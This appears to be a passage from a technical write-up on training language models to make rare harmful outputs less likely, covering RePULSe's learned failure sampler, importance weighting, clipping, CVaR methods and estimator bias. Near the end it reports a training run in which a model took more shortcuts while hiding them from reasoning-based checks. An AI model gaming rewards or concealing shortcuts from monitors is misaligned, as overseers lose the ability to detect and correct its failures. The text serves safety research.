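Training against a sampled failure rate requires examples of failure, but a model produces fewer of them as its training succeeds. A second model, the *sampler*, can supply them. It trains alongside the main model and learns to produce the failures that the main model is still most likely to produce, and the main model is trained to make those failures less probable. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) developed this design for language models in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* and called it RePULSe. The sampler is a proposal in the sense of importance sampling, but its outputs are used for training instead of measurement.

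### One training step

Let *P*(*x*) be the main model's probability of giving the response *x*, *Q*(*x*) the sampler's, and *R*(*x*) the score that a reward model gives the response. The sampler should learn to imitate the distribution

*σ*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)*φ*(*x*)/*Z*,

where *φ*(*x*) is large for bad responses and *Z* is the sum of *P*(*x*)*φ*(*x*) over all responses. Zhao and colleagues consider two versions. In the threshold version, *φ* is 1 if the reward is below a limit and 0 otherwise, so *σ* is the ideal proposal *Q*\* from the importance-sampling section. In the exponential version, *φ* is e<sup>−*βR*(*x*)</sup>, and a larger *β* puts more emphasis on the lowest rewards. Both versions contain *P*(*x*), so among equally bad responses *σ* favours those that the main model is likelier to give. It also shifts as the main model learns. In limited tests, a *σ* based on the original model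 throughout did worse.

For each prompt, a training step goes as follows.

1. The sampler writes *K* responses and the reward model scores them.
2. Each response gets the weight *P*(*x*)*φ*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), divided by the sum of these weights over the *K* responses.
3. An update moves the sampler closer to *σ*.
4. The weighted average of *S*(*x*) = ∇log *P*(*x*) over the same responses gives the direction that would make them more probable under the main model.
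5. The main model writes its own responses, which give an ordinary policy gradient for raising the average reward.
6. The main model's update follows that policy gradient minus *c* times the direction from step 4, where *c* is the strength of the suppression.

Dividing by the sum in step 2 is called *self-normalised importance sampling*. It avoids the need to know *Z*, which for the threshold version is the unknown failure rate. In the earlier worked example, the sampled failures were three "account locked" emails with weights of 3.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> and two "refund" emails with weights of 0.8 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. In the threshold version only these failures count, and after division each "account locked" email has a weight of 0.29 and each "refund" email 0.07. The "account locked" emails together get 86% of the total weight and the "refund" emails 14%, close to their 80% and 20% shares of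 the main model's failures. If training made both emails a thousand times rarer, these weights would stay the same, so training would still push against them as strongly as before.

The division introduces some bias, because the divisor depends on the sample. With *K* = 1, every response gets a weight of 1. Suppose the sampler produces only failures and writes the two kinds of email equally often. With one response, the "account locked" emails get 50% of the push on average, and with four they get 74%, still short of the unbiased 80%. Zhao and colleagues used four or five responses per prompt in their main experiments.

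The first version of the method used an ordinary policy gradient on the sampler's responses as its suppression term, with the average reward as the baseline. Nearly all of these responses were bad, so the update raised the probability of bad responses that scored above average, and the main model soon learned to give them. The final method lowers the log-probability of every sampled response instead.

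### What the suppression term lowers

The suppression term is the gradient of log *Z*. Since *φ*(*x*) does not depend on the main model's parameters,

∇log *Z* = Σ *φ*(*x*)∇*P*(*x*)/*Z* = Σ (*P*(*x*)*φ*(*x*)/*Z*) × ∇log *P*(*x*) = Σ *σ*(*x*)*S*(*x*).

In the threshold version, *Z* is the failure rate *p*, so the term is the gradient of log *p*, and its strength stays constant as failures get rarer. On average, it has the same effect as subtracting *c*/*p* from the reward of each failure. With *c* = 0.1 and *p* = 10<sup>-5</sup>, that penalty is 10,000, while ordinary rewards in one of the experiments ran from about −7 to 7. Ordinary training with this penalty would produce the same average update, but the penalty would apply to only about one rollout in 100,000.

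In the exponential version, *Z* is the average of e<sup>−*βR*</sup>, a smoothed failure rate to which every response contributes. The smoothing helps the sampler learn, because when none of its responses falls below the threshold, the threshold version gives no signal, while the exponential version still shows which responses were worst. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is why the exponential version worked better, and they used it in their experiments.

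But log *Z* can fall without the failure rate changing much. The best results generally came with *β* between 5 and 30. At *β* = 5, a response with a reward of −7 gets e<sup>10</sup> (about 22,000) times as much weight as an equally probable one with a reward of −5. The suppression term therefore acts mainly on the worst responses, even if slightly less bad ones are thousands of times as common.

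Zhao and colleagues also normalise the weights separately for each prompt, so every prompt gets the same total weight, however safe it already is. On a harmless prompt, that weight goes to the sampler's worst answers, even if they aren't dangerous. One trained sampler, asked about the health benefits of drinking water, drifted into a list of metals in urine. Suppressing nonsense like this may be useful, but it doesn't make dangerous answers rarer.

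### Reweighted and unweighted failures

A trainer who has collected failures from a sampler can use them in three ways, and each lowers a different quantity.

| Weight on each of the sampler's failures | What the average update lowers |
|---|---|
| *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) | The failure rate *p* |
| *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), divided by the sum of these weights | Approximately log *p* |
| The same for all | The average of log *P*(*x*) over the sampler's failures |

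The first keeps the original objective. Its updates are correct on average as long as the sampler can produce every failure that the main model can, though a poor sampler makes them noisy. The second changes the size of the update but, with enough samples, still divides it among failures according to how often the main model produces them.

Unweighted training divides the push according to how often the *sampler* produces each failure. In the email example, each kind would get half, although the main model writes one four times as often as the other. If training then reduced the "refund" email's probability from 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-12</sup>, that email would still get half of the push, but its correct share would be about one part in 8 million.

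For a fixed sampler, the quantity in the last row of the table differs from the propensity bound, the lower bound on log *p* that Transluce introduced, only by a constant. Unweighted training therefore pushes down a lower bound, which can fall a long way while the failure rate stays the same, because the main model may have stopped producing the kinds of failure the sampler tends to draw while still failing in other ways.

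There are still reasons to train without importance weights. No single failure can dominate an update, and the model is also trained against failures that are almost impossible today but may become likely under an attack or after further fine-tuning. This objective is broader than reducing the current failure rate, so the developer needs to measure that rate separately to see how it changed.

### Keeping the sampler broad

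The weights can correct the proportions only among failures that the sampler produces, so the sampler has to produce as many kinds of failure as possible. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the sampler to minimise the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as the cross-entropy method, with *σ* in place of *Q*\*.

This loss is called *mass-covering* because it becomes large when *Q* gives little probability to something common under *σ*. The reverse divergence, called *mode-seeking*, averages over *Q* instead of *σ* and hardly penalises such a gap. A developer would minimise the reverse divergence by training the sampler with ordinary reinforcement learning to earn low rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the main model.

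Suppose again that 80% of the main model's failures are "account locked" emails and 20% are "refund" emails.

| Sampler's failures | Mass-covering loss | Mode-seeking loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% "account locked", 50% "refund" | 0.19 | 0.223 |
| 99.9% "account locked", 0.1% "refund" | 0.88 | 0.217 |

The mode-seeking loss is slightly lower for the narrow sampler, which would almost never supply a "refund" email to train on. A model learning to give good answers may only need to find one good kind, but it has to avoid every kind of failure.

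The update adapts a rule from twisted sequential Monte Carlo, using the ratio of the sampler's probability for each token to the main model's as the twist. A simpler rule raises the probability of the sampler's responses according to their weights. When all the responses to a prompt were identical, this made that response even more likely, so the sampler could get stuck on it. The adapted rule adds a second term that averages zero but exactly cancels the update in that case. The simpler rule did about as well in a toy experiment but worse in the larger ones. The adapted rule still estimates the mass-covering loss from the sampler's own responses, so a kind of failure the sampler never produces contributes nothing to the estimate.

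### The experiments

In the toy experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a small, old model, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier gave the rewards, and a response was bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the responses were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a bad response exactly. Ordinary policy-gradient training reduced this probability quickly at first but little after that. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level with almost the same average reward. However, nothing in this experiment rewarded sensible text, and the trained model typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor".

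The main experiments added a penalty for moving away from the original model.

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Bad response | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Test responses per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

Training used 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some meant to elicit harm. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods by plotting the share of bad responses on new prompts against the average reward minus the penalty. With such a penalty, some trade-off between the two is unavoidable near the optimum, because the model with the highest penalised reward still gives some bad responses. RePULSe achieved better combinations of the two measures than the alternatives, which included proximal policy optimisation (PPO, a standard policy-gradient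 method) and policy gradients with extra penalties for low rewards. For SmolLM, it did better only at the lower rates of bad responses.

A version that kept the same suppression term but used the main model as its own sampler did worse, which suggests that the learned sampler was responsible for at least part of the gain.

RePULSe generates two sets of responses at each step, so Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of responses. As a result, RePULSe went through the prompts twice while the alternatives went through them four times, and its main model got half as many updates. RePULSe's lead was larger when all the methods got the same number of updates.

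These experiments are more convincing for moderately rare failures than for very rare ones. Zhao and colleagues also compared the average return on the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's responses and the worst 0.3% of Llama's, choosing those shares to match the rewards of the bad responses. That suggests failure rates of about one in 10,000 for SmolLM and three in 1,000 for Llama. At SmolLM's rate, each run's test would contain only about five bad responses, although averaging over ten runs helps.

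The same reward model provided the training signal and decided which test responses were bad, so the tests can't show whether the main model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The 20-token limit can also make it hard to tell whether a response is a refusal. When asked how to steal a friend's car, the trained SmolLM praised the question, said that as an AI it had no personal experiences or emotions, and reached the limit at the word "but". The trained Llama model, which had a higher token limit, clearly refused.

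The attack test used ten new prompts, such as a request for help with tax fraud. For each one, an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient ran for 250 steps, searching for ten extra tokens that would make a chosen harmful opening to the response more likely. The attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 responses was bad. This is a demanding standard, since a model that responds badly to an attacked prompt 1% of the time would almost certainly fail, and one that does so 0.01% of the time would fail about one time in ten. RePULSe appeared to lower the attack's success rate, though for Llama mainly when the suppression was strong. With ten prompts, each success changes a run's rate by ten percentage points.

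### Scale, exploration and convergence

Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe's performance relative to the alternatives to depend on how close the main model is to the end of its training. In their main settings, doubling the training of the alternatives brought only modest gains, so giving up half the updates did RePULSe little harm. With weaker penalties for moving away from the original model, training took longer to settle, and RePULSe still beat the alternatives after two passes through the prompts but was far behind them after four. They believe RePULSe would eventually do better than the alternatives with much more training, as it did in the toy experiment.

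They also expect exploration to become harder with larger models. The sampler has to adapt to a changing main model and keep finding new kinds of failure. If the main model is already very safe, the sampler's early responses may contain almost nothing bad to learn from. The exponential version of *σ* can gradually lead a sampler towards failures, but only if the reward falls gradually on the way to them.

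Longer responses are also a problem for RePULSe, as they are for importance sampling in general. If one of an agent's long rollouts got nearly all the weight, RePULSe would in effect train on one response per prompt.

### Rare events outside the model

Researchers had used importance sampling for rare events in reinforcement learning long before this, but usually for events in the environment. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) considered events such as a failed network link or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. These happen with a known small probability whatever the agent does, and a simulator can make them more common. If it raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, each event gets a weight of 0.002 and each ordinary step a weight of 1.998. Their algorithm, which evaluates a fixed policy without improving it, adjusts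 the simulated probability according to how much the events contribute to the expected reward.

Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, also trained the policy. Their method learns which simulator settings make the policy gradient least noisy, so nobody has to know beforehand which events matter. In one test, a car had to climb out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties became 1,000 times as large. They weight every episode so that the average gradient stays unchanged, and they prove that under certain conditions a poor choice of settings only slows learning.

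Rare behaviours of a language model are harder to sample than rare weather in a robot's simulator. No simulator setting makes a model more likely to write a deceptive email in response to an unchanged prompt, so the sampler has to be another version of the model. The importance weight of each email then depends on the probability of every token in it, whereas a gust of wind needs only one known ratio. The sampler also has to keep adapting, because training lowers the probability of the email but leaves the probability of a gust unchanged. Finally, the robot learns how to handle gusts, while the language model has to learn not to write the email at all.

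Methods for estimating failure rates also differ in whether they change the agent's actions or its environment. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) learns a proposal distribution for the actions, so the environment's probabilities cancel from the importance weight. For a deterministic policy, it instead treats the environment's random inputs as the actions. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the agent unchanged and learns an environment that makes it fail. In a small grid world with a failure rate of about 0.4%, this method needed 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling.

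A tool-using agent can fail in both ways. A tester can make a simulated tool return misleading errors more often and correct for it with a single ratio. But if the agent on rare occasions deletes data even when its tools work normally, the tester needs a sampler for the agent's own choices.

### Training on the worst few per cent

Another approach trains on the worst outcomes. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level *α* is the average reward among the worst fraction *α* of rollouts, for example the worst 5%. The usual method draws a batch of rollouts, keeps that fraction and discards the rest.

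If a failure gets a reward of −1 and any other rollout gets 0, the CVaR (the mean reward over the worst fraction *α* of rollouts) is −*p*/*α* as long as the failure rate *p* is below *α*. Raising it is then the same as lowering *p* with a larger learning rate. If *p* is 10<sup>-5</sup> and *α* is 5%, the worst 5% of rollouts would include about 5,000 harmless ones for every failure. If *p* is above *α*, the worst fraction contains only failures, which all have the same reward, so the CVaR stays at −1 and the gradient is zero.

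Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this second problem "blindness to success". In their maze, a short path to the goal passes a spot where a guard, present 20% of the time, deducts a large, variable number of points. A longer path avoids the guard. The agent also loses a point per step, up to 32. At a level of 5%, the ordinary method trained on the worst 20 of the 400 episodes in each batch. At some points in training, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 20. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal in any of the worst 20. Those episodes all had the same score of −32, so the agent learned nothing from them.

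The remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. It starts by training on all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, the cross-entropy method makes the simulator produce dangerous conditions more often, which in the maze means more frequent guards and higher fees. The agent therefore sees successful strategies under bad conditions. Both parts were necessary in the maze. Without the sampler, the agent learned the short path, and without the gradual narrowing, it failed to learn the long one. In a driving game, CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other methods.

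Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the worst share *α* would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most *α* times its usual value, which makes up for the discarded episodes. In practice they limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for stability. If the sampler makes a condition 50 times as common, its correct weight is 0.02, but the limit raises it to 0.2, so training counts the condition ten times too heavily. Limiting the weights therefore moves training part of the way towards unweighted training.

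Language-model versions have mostly kept the simpler sampling. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model for a range of levels, so that a user can choose more or less caution when running it. A small network predicts the reward *η* that marks off the worst share for each prompt and level, and training maximises

*η* − (1/*α*) × average of max(*η* − reward, 0).

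They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, eight times the size of the largest in the RePULSe experiments. A single model performed nearly as well as separate models trained for each level. But all the responses come from the model being trained, so lowering the level gives rare failures more weight without making them more likely to be sampled. At a level of 10<sup>-5</sup>, only about one response in 100,000 would fall below *η*, and the formula would multiply its shortfall by 100,000.

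### Searching for prompts instead of responses

Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model fail, whereas RePULSe takes the prompts as given and searches for bad responses to them. According to Zhao and colleagues, the adversarial-training methods they know of find prompts, sample the main model's responses to them, and filter the results.

Training on prompts found by adversarial search is often good enough, because a successful search turns a rare failure into a common one. If the deceptive-email request has a failure rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> and a reworded version has one of 10%, collecting 25 failures takes about 250 rollouts instead of 2.5 million. But what the model learns from the unusual wording may not carry over to the ordinary one. RePULSe trains on the ordinary wording directly. It is a poor fit for a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains some trigger,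 since training on prompts without the trigger would lower a rate that was already negligible. The two methods can also be combined by using the sampler to find further failures on prompts found by adversarial search.

The distinction between weighted and unweighted training also applies to prompts. Training equally on every prompt that a search finds lowers the failure rate on the distribution of prompts the search produces. To lower the average rate in real use, the trainer would have to weight each prompt by how often users send it. Strange strings of tokens would then get almost no weight, because users almost never send them. Developers who are mainly worried about attackers may well prefer the search's distribution.

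Both approaches create something harmful on purpose. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable sampler could do serious damage if someone stole, leaked or released it, though they add that anyone could build something similar by training a model on negated rewards. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately inducing many severe failures may be dangerous even during evaluation, which is one reason they prefer extrapolation. A developer can keep a text sampler's responses private, but a sampler for agents would have to take harmful actions to produce training data, so it could run only in a simulated environment. Its failures would be useful only if the main model behaved the same way there as in real use.

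## How estimator bias damages safety training

A trainer who uses a low-compute estimate of a failure rate also trains on the estimate's errors. The harm depends on whether an error affects all failures alike. If an estimator gives every failure half its proper weight, the estimated gradient is half as long but points in the right direction, which is like halving the learning rate. If it gives one failure mode full weight and another almost none, training does little to reduce the undercounted one.

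Suppose failures fall into modes A and B, with rates *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> that add up to *p*. An estimator that counts the modes with factors *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> gives, on average, the gradient

*c*<sub>A</sub>∇*p*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>∇*p*<sub>B</sub>.

If both factors equal *c*, this is *c*∇*p*. If they differ, training minimises *c*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> instead of the failure rate. (Putting a noisy estimate into a curved objective, such as a ceiling, adds a separate bias even when both factors are 1.)

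A pure scaling error can still matter. If helpfulness training exerts a constant push towards compliance, halving the safety gradient doubles the failure rate at which the two effects balance. The trainer can compensate by doubling the penalty, but only if they know the scaling factor. An estimate that is half the true rate would also let a model reach twice its failure-rate ceiling.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for what an update does to any behaviour. Let *ω* be a rollout's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The change in the behaviour's rate is the covariance of *ω* with a score that is 1 if the rollout shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. For mode B this works out as

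change in *p*<sub>B</sub> = *p*<sub>B</sub> × (average *ω* over B's rollouts − 1).

Mode B therefore becomes rarer only if the update makes B's rollouts less probable, regardless of its effect on A's. The formula also applies to behaviours that the reward does not score. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

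### How training enlarges a small bias

Suppose a model writes the deceptive email in two ways. In mode A it just writes the email, at a rate of 9 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. In mode B it first warns that sending the email would be illegal, at a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>. The trainer's proposal samples a refusal half the time, mode A nearly half the time, and mode B once in a million rollouts. With 1,000 rollouts per update, 99.9% of updates contain no mode B email, and in those updates the estimate is about 9 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. Most testers would consider this estimate excellent, since it is only 10% below the true rate of 10<sup>-4</sup>.

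The table shows what happens if training makes mode A rarer and leaves mode B unchanged.

| Reduction in A | Typical estimate | True rate | True rate ÷ estimate | B's share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 1.1 | 10% |
| 10-fold | 9 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2.1 | 53% |
| 100-fold | 9 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 12 | 92% |
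| 1,000-fold | 9 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 112 | 99% |

The estimate falls a thousandfold while the true rate falls tenfold, even though the proposal is no worse than it was at the start. Training removed the failures that the estimator could detect, so the share it missed rose from a tenth to nearly all. With a correct gradient, training would have shifted towards reducing B as A became rarer. EleutherAI's estimates missed the most common exploits even before any such training, so its researchers doubt that the method can train exploits away.

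The table assumes that training against A does not affect B. The two modes may share a cause, such as a general willingness to help with fraud, in which case training against one should reduce both. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models this carry-over mathematically. A trainer corrects an agent in some situations, and the agent adjusts a general bias that also governs its choices elsewhere, so the trainer does best to over-correct in the trained situations. But if the agent's bias could take any form, carry-over has no value in their model, because correcting the agent in one situation need not affect its behaviour in another. A language model could learn to stop complying with fraud, or only to avoid complying without a warning, and an estimate that misses mode B would be the same in both cases.

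### Clipped weights

With exact importance weights, the average update in this example would be correct. A mode A email has a weight of 0.00018 and a mode B email has a weight of 10. One update in 1,000 contains a mode B email, and that update is about 100 times the usual size. It makes up for the 999 updates that contain no mode B email, but a single update that large could damage the model.

Trainers therefore usually cap the weights. A cap of 2 leaves the weights of refusals and mode A emails unchanged and cuts the weight of mode B emails from 10 to 2, so *c*<sub>A</sub> is 1 and *c*<sub>B</sub> is 0.2. Mode B would still become rarer, but more slowly. If helpfulness training pushed its rate up with constant strength, the rate would settle at five times the level it would have reached with exact weights. Discarding rollouts with a weight above 2 would make *c*<sub>B</sub> zero. Capping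 the length of the whole update, another common safeguard, also weakens training against mode B, because it shortens the updates that contain mode B emails.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves an upper limit on the bias from clipping. The limit is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the amount by which the gap between the two models' probabilities exceeds what the clipping range allows. If we treat each mode as a single token, only mode B contributes to the sum in the example, and the limit is 8 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. That is 8% of the original failure rate of 10<sup>-4</sup>, but 79% of the failure rate after training has cut mode A a thousandfold. A limit that is small in absolute terms can therefore become large relative to the failure rate as that rate shrinks.

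Reinforcement learning for language models routinely uses importance weights to correct for differences between the model that generated the rollouts and the model being trained, even when nobody is looking for rare failures. Trainers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, so the later updates use text from an earlier version of the model. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even with identical parameters. The best recent evidence on clipping comes from attempts to correct this numerical mismatch.

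Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why a fixed cap falls unevenly. If the two programs disagree by a factor e<sup>*ε*</sup> about the odds of a token, and the training program gives it probability *p*, its weight is

*p* + (1 − *p*)e<sup>*ε*</sup>.

When the disagreement is threefold, a token with a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 2.8, while one with a probability of 0.99 gets 1.02. A cap of 2 therefore reduces only the first token's weight. Yu and colleagues cap the disagreement instead of the weight. They trained Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a small open model, on school maths problems and averaged its accuracy over five sets of problems and three runs.

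| Treatment of the weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% |
| No weights | 31.0% |
| Exact weights | 32.5% |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4% |
| Fixed cap of 1.13 | 8.9% |
| Cap on the disagreement | 34.8% |
| Cap on the disagreement, with low weights raised | 6.0% |

The fixed cap of 1.13 trimmed 4.3% of tokens and the cap on the disagreement trimmed 3.8%, so the number of trimmed tokens can't explain the gap of 26 percentage points. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to which tokens each cap trimmed, though the three runs with the cap of 1.13 also differed widely from one another. Raising low weights did severe damage. Those weights contributed only 0.04% of the variance, so raising them added bias and removed almost no noise.

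These experiments used mathematics tasks, so their relevance to rare failures is an inference. But a response that a model gives once in 100,000 attempts must contain some very improbable tokens, or a long series of moderately improbable ones. A fixed cap reduces the weights of such tokens when those weights are high, which weakens training against failures that the sampling model produces less often than the model being trained.

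Errors in the probabilities may not average out either. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary generating software with a version whose probabilities match the training software exactly. With a 30-billion-parameter model, training reward reached 0.753 with the exact version but fell to 0.255 with the ordinary one. In other runs, the mismatch distorted the update more for tokens that training was meant to make less likely, which in safety training would be the failures. In the first ten steps of one small model's training, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction, while none did with the exact version.

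Capping individual token weights and rejecting responses with a large total mismatch together came close to the exact version. However, choosing the thresholds is largely guesswork without that version to compare against. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that caps and rejection sometimes only delayed training collapse.

The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO can change how varied a model's choices are even when rewards are random. The rule stops raising a well-rewarded token's probability once it has grown by a set fraction, and stops lowering a badly rewarded token's probability once it has shrunk by a set fraction. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses training with random rewards and finds that the limit on increases makes choices less varied, while the limit on decreases makes them more varied. Safety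 training relies mostly on decreases, so clipping could make unusual tokens more likely, including those that begin rare failures. However, the paper's tests on real tasks concerned mathematical reasoning.

A trainer can calculate how much gradient the clipping removed. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) does this for agents. It finds that the amount fluctuates more late in training and is large when the rollouts come from a model that differs a lot from the current one. In the two-mode example, the amount would be zero in 99.9% of updates, because a trainer can't clip an email that the proposal never produced. ACER, an older method described in *EPIC* (2026), combines capped weights with an explicit correction for the bias. It computes that correction from the current model's own choices, so for whole responses it would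 again depend on sampling rare failures.

### Small batches and stale proposals

Self-normalisation divides each weight by the batch's total, so no failure can get more than 100% of a batch's weight. In the two-mode example, about one in 500,000 of the proposal's failures is in mode B. If each batch contains five failures, mode B appears in one batch in 100,000 and gets nearly all of that batch's weight. Its average share is therefore 0.001%, when it should be 10%. Averaging over more batches doesn't help, because every batch has the same bias. Larger batches do help, but here each would need hundreds of thousands of failures. Training also keeps pushing against mode A at full strength after A has become negligible, so it can look productive long after it has stopped making the model much safer.

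A good proposal can also become stale as the main model changes. Suppose each update changes each token's log-probability by about 0.01, in random directions. For a 1,000-token response, the variance of the log-weight then grows by 0.1 per update and reaches 5 after 50 updates. About one failure in 80 then contributes half of the average weight, so small samples usually underestimate the rate. If the updates keep pushing each token in the same direction, the variance reaches 5 after seven updates.

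A frozen proposal also tends to make the estimate fall faster than the true rate, because it keeps producing the failures that the main model used to favour, which training has been suppressing, and misses any new failure modes. If the trainer reuses old importance weights to save computation, the estimate instead stays too high for suppressed failures and too low for those that have become more common. RePULSe trains its sampler alongside the main model to limit staleness, but this can't recover a failure mode that the sampler never finds.

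### Splitting, control variates and extrapolation

If the progress score in multilevel splitting discards emails that open with a warning, training neglects mode B, exactly as in the table. Training can also make an accurate score inaccurate, because when only emails with compliant openings are penalised, a growing share of the remaining failures open some other way.

If all the failures in a batch descend from one early sample, the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high, and the update targets only failures that share that sample's opening. Starting a fresh search for every update lets these errors partly cancel over time. If the trainer starts each search from the previous update's failures to save time, descendants of the same samples keep appearing, and the estimate reflects failures that training has already suppressed.

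A control variate can bias an estimate upward or downward once its assumed mean is out of date. For example, suppose a low-compute judge catches 90% of failures and flags one harmless rollout in 10,000. At a failure rate of 10<sup>-4</sup>, it flags 1.9 × 10<sup>-4</sup> of all rollouts, and the best coefficient is 0.47. Training then reduces the failure rate to 10<sup>-5</sup>, but the trainer keeps the old mean and coefficient.

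| Judge's false-positive rate after training | True failure rate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-4</sup>, as before | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> |

In the first row, the judge flags fewer rollouts than expected, and the estimator wrongly treats the shortfall as chance and corrects upwards. In the second row, a change in the model's style has doubled the false alarms, and the estimator corrects downwards, leaving an estimate ten times too low. Running the cheap judge on fresh rollouts at each update avoids both errors.

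Extrapolation is especially fragile because it magnifies any change training makes to the measured points. In the earlier example, a blend with a less safe model failed 10% of the time when the target's share was 0.2 and 1% when it was 0.4, which implied a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> for the target. Suppose training lowers the rate at 0.4 to 0.1% and leaves the rate at 0.2 unchanged. The line becomes twice as steep, and the estimate for the target falls to 10<sup>-9</sup>. If the target's actual rate has fallen only tenfold, to 10<sup>-6</sup>, the estimate is a thousand times too low. If training had instead lowered the rate at 0.2 to 1% and left the rate at 0.4 unchanged, the line would be flat and the estimate would be 1%, which is far too high.

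### Lowering the measured rate without lowering the true one

So far the estimator's errors have been side effects. They can also become what training optimises. Suppose a judge catches a share *r* of failures, so that the measured rate is *pr*. Its gradient is

∇(*pr*) = *r*∇*p* + *p*∇*r*.

The term *r*∇*p* is the right gradient, scaled down, but *p*∇*r* rewards the model for making its failures harder to detect. Halving *r* lowers the measured rate as much as halving *p*, and training will favour whichever is easier.

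*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. The run was small and not part of any production model, and its results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

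A judge that relied on the written reasoning would have caught at most 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the true rate had stayed the same, the measured rate would have fallen by 28%. If the true rate had risen by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, the measured rate would still have fallen by about 10%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the incident to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

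No model has to intend any of this. A shortcut that the model doesn't mention keeps the task's reward and avoids the penalty, so Soubki and colleagues' formula predicts that it will become more common. The evidence is mixed on whether models also come to care about pleasing the grader. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for such "reward seekers", and vigji (2026) applied it to the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and found no such effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help a developer find out whether a penalty is reducing failures or hiding them.

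A control variate can cause a similar problem even when its mean is up to date. The corrected outcome is *Y* − *b*(*F* − *μ*), where *Y* is the trusted label, *F* is the cheap judge's verdict and *μ* is the mean of *F*. Its average is correct, but if the trainer uses it as the penalty for each rollout, the average gradient is ∇*p* − *b*∇*μ*, and the second term pushes the model to trigger the cheap judge more often. With *b* = 0.47, a harmless rollout that the judge flags gets a bonus of 0.47 relative to one it doesn't flag. To get the right gradient, the trainer has to add *b*∇*μ* back, estimating it from the cheap judge's verdicts on a much larger set of rollouts.

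### Estimates that are too low or too high

An estimate that is too low can end training early. It can also reduce the weight of a penalty tied to a ceiling, so that the model becomes more willing to comply while it is still over that ceiling. In the two-mode example, a developer with a million uses a day would expect one deceptive email every 11 days but get about ten a day.

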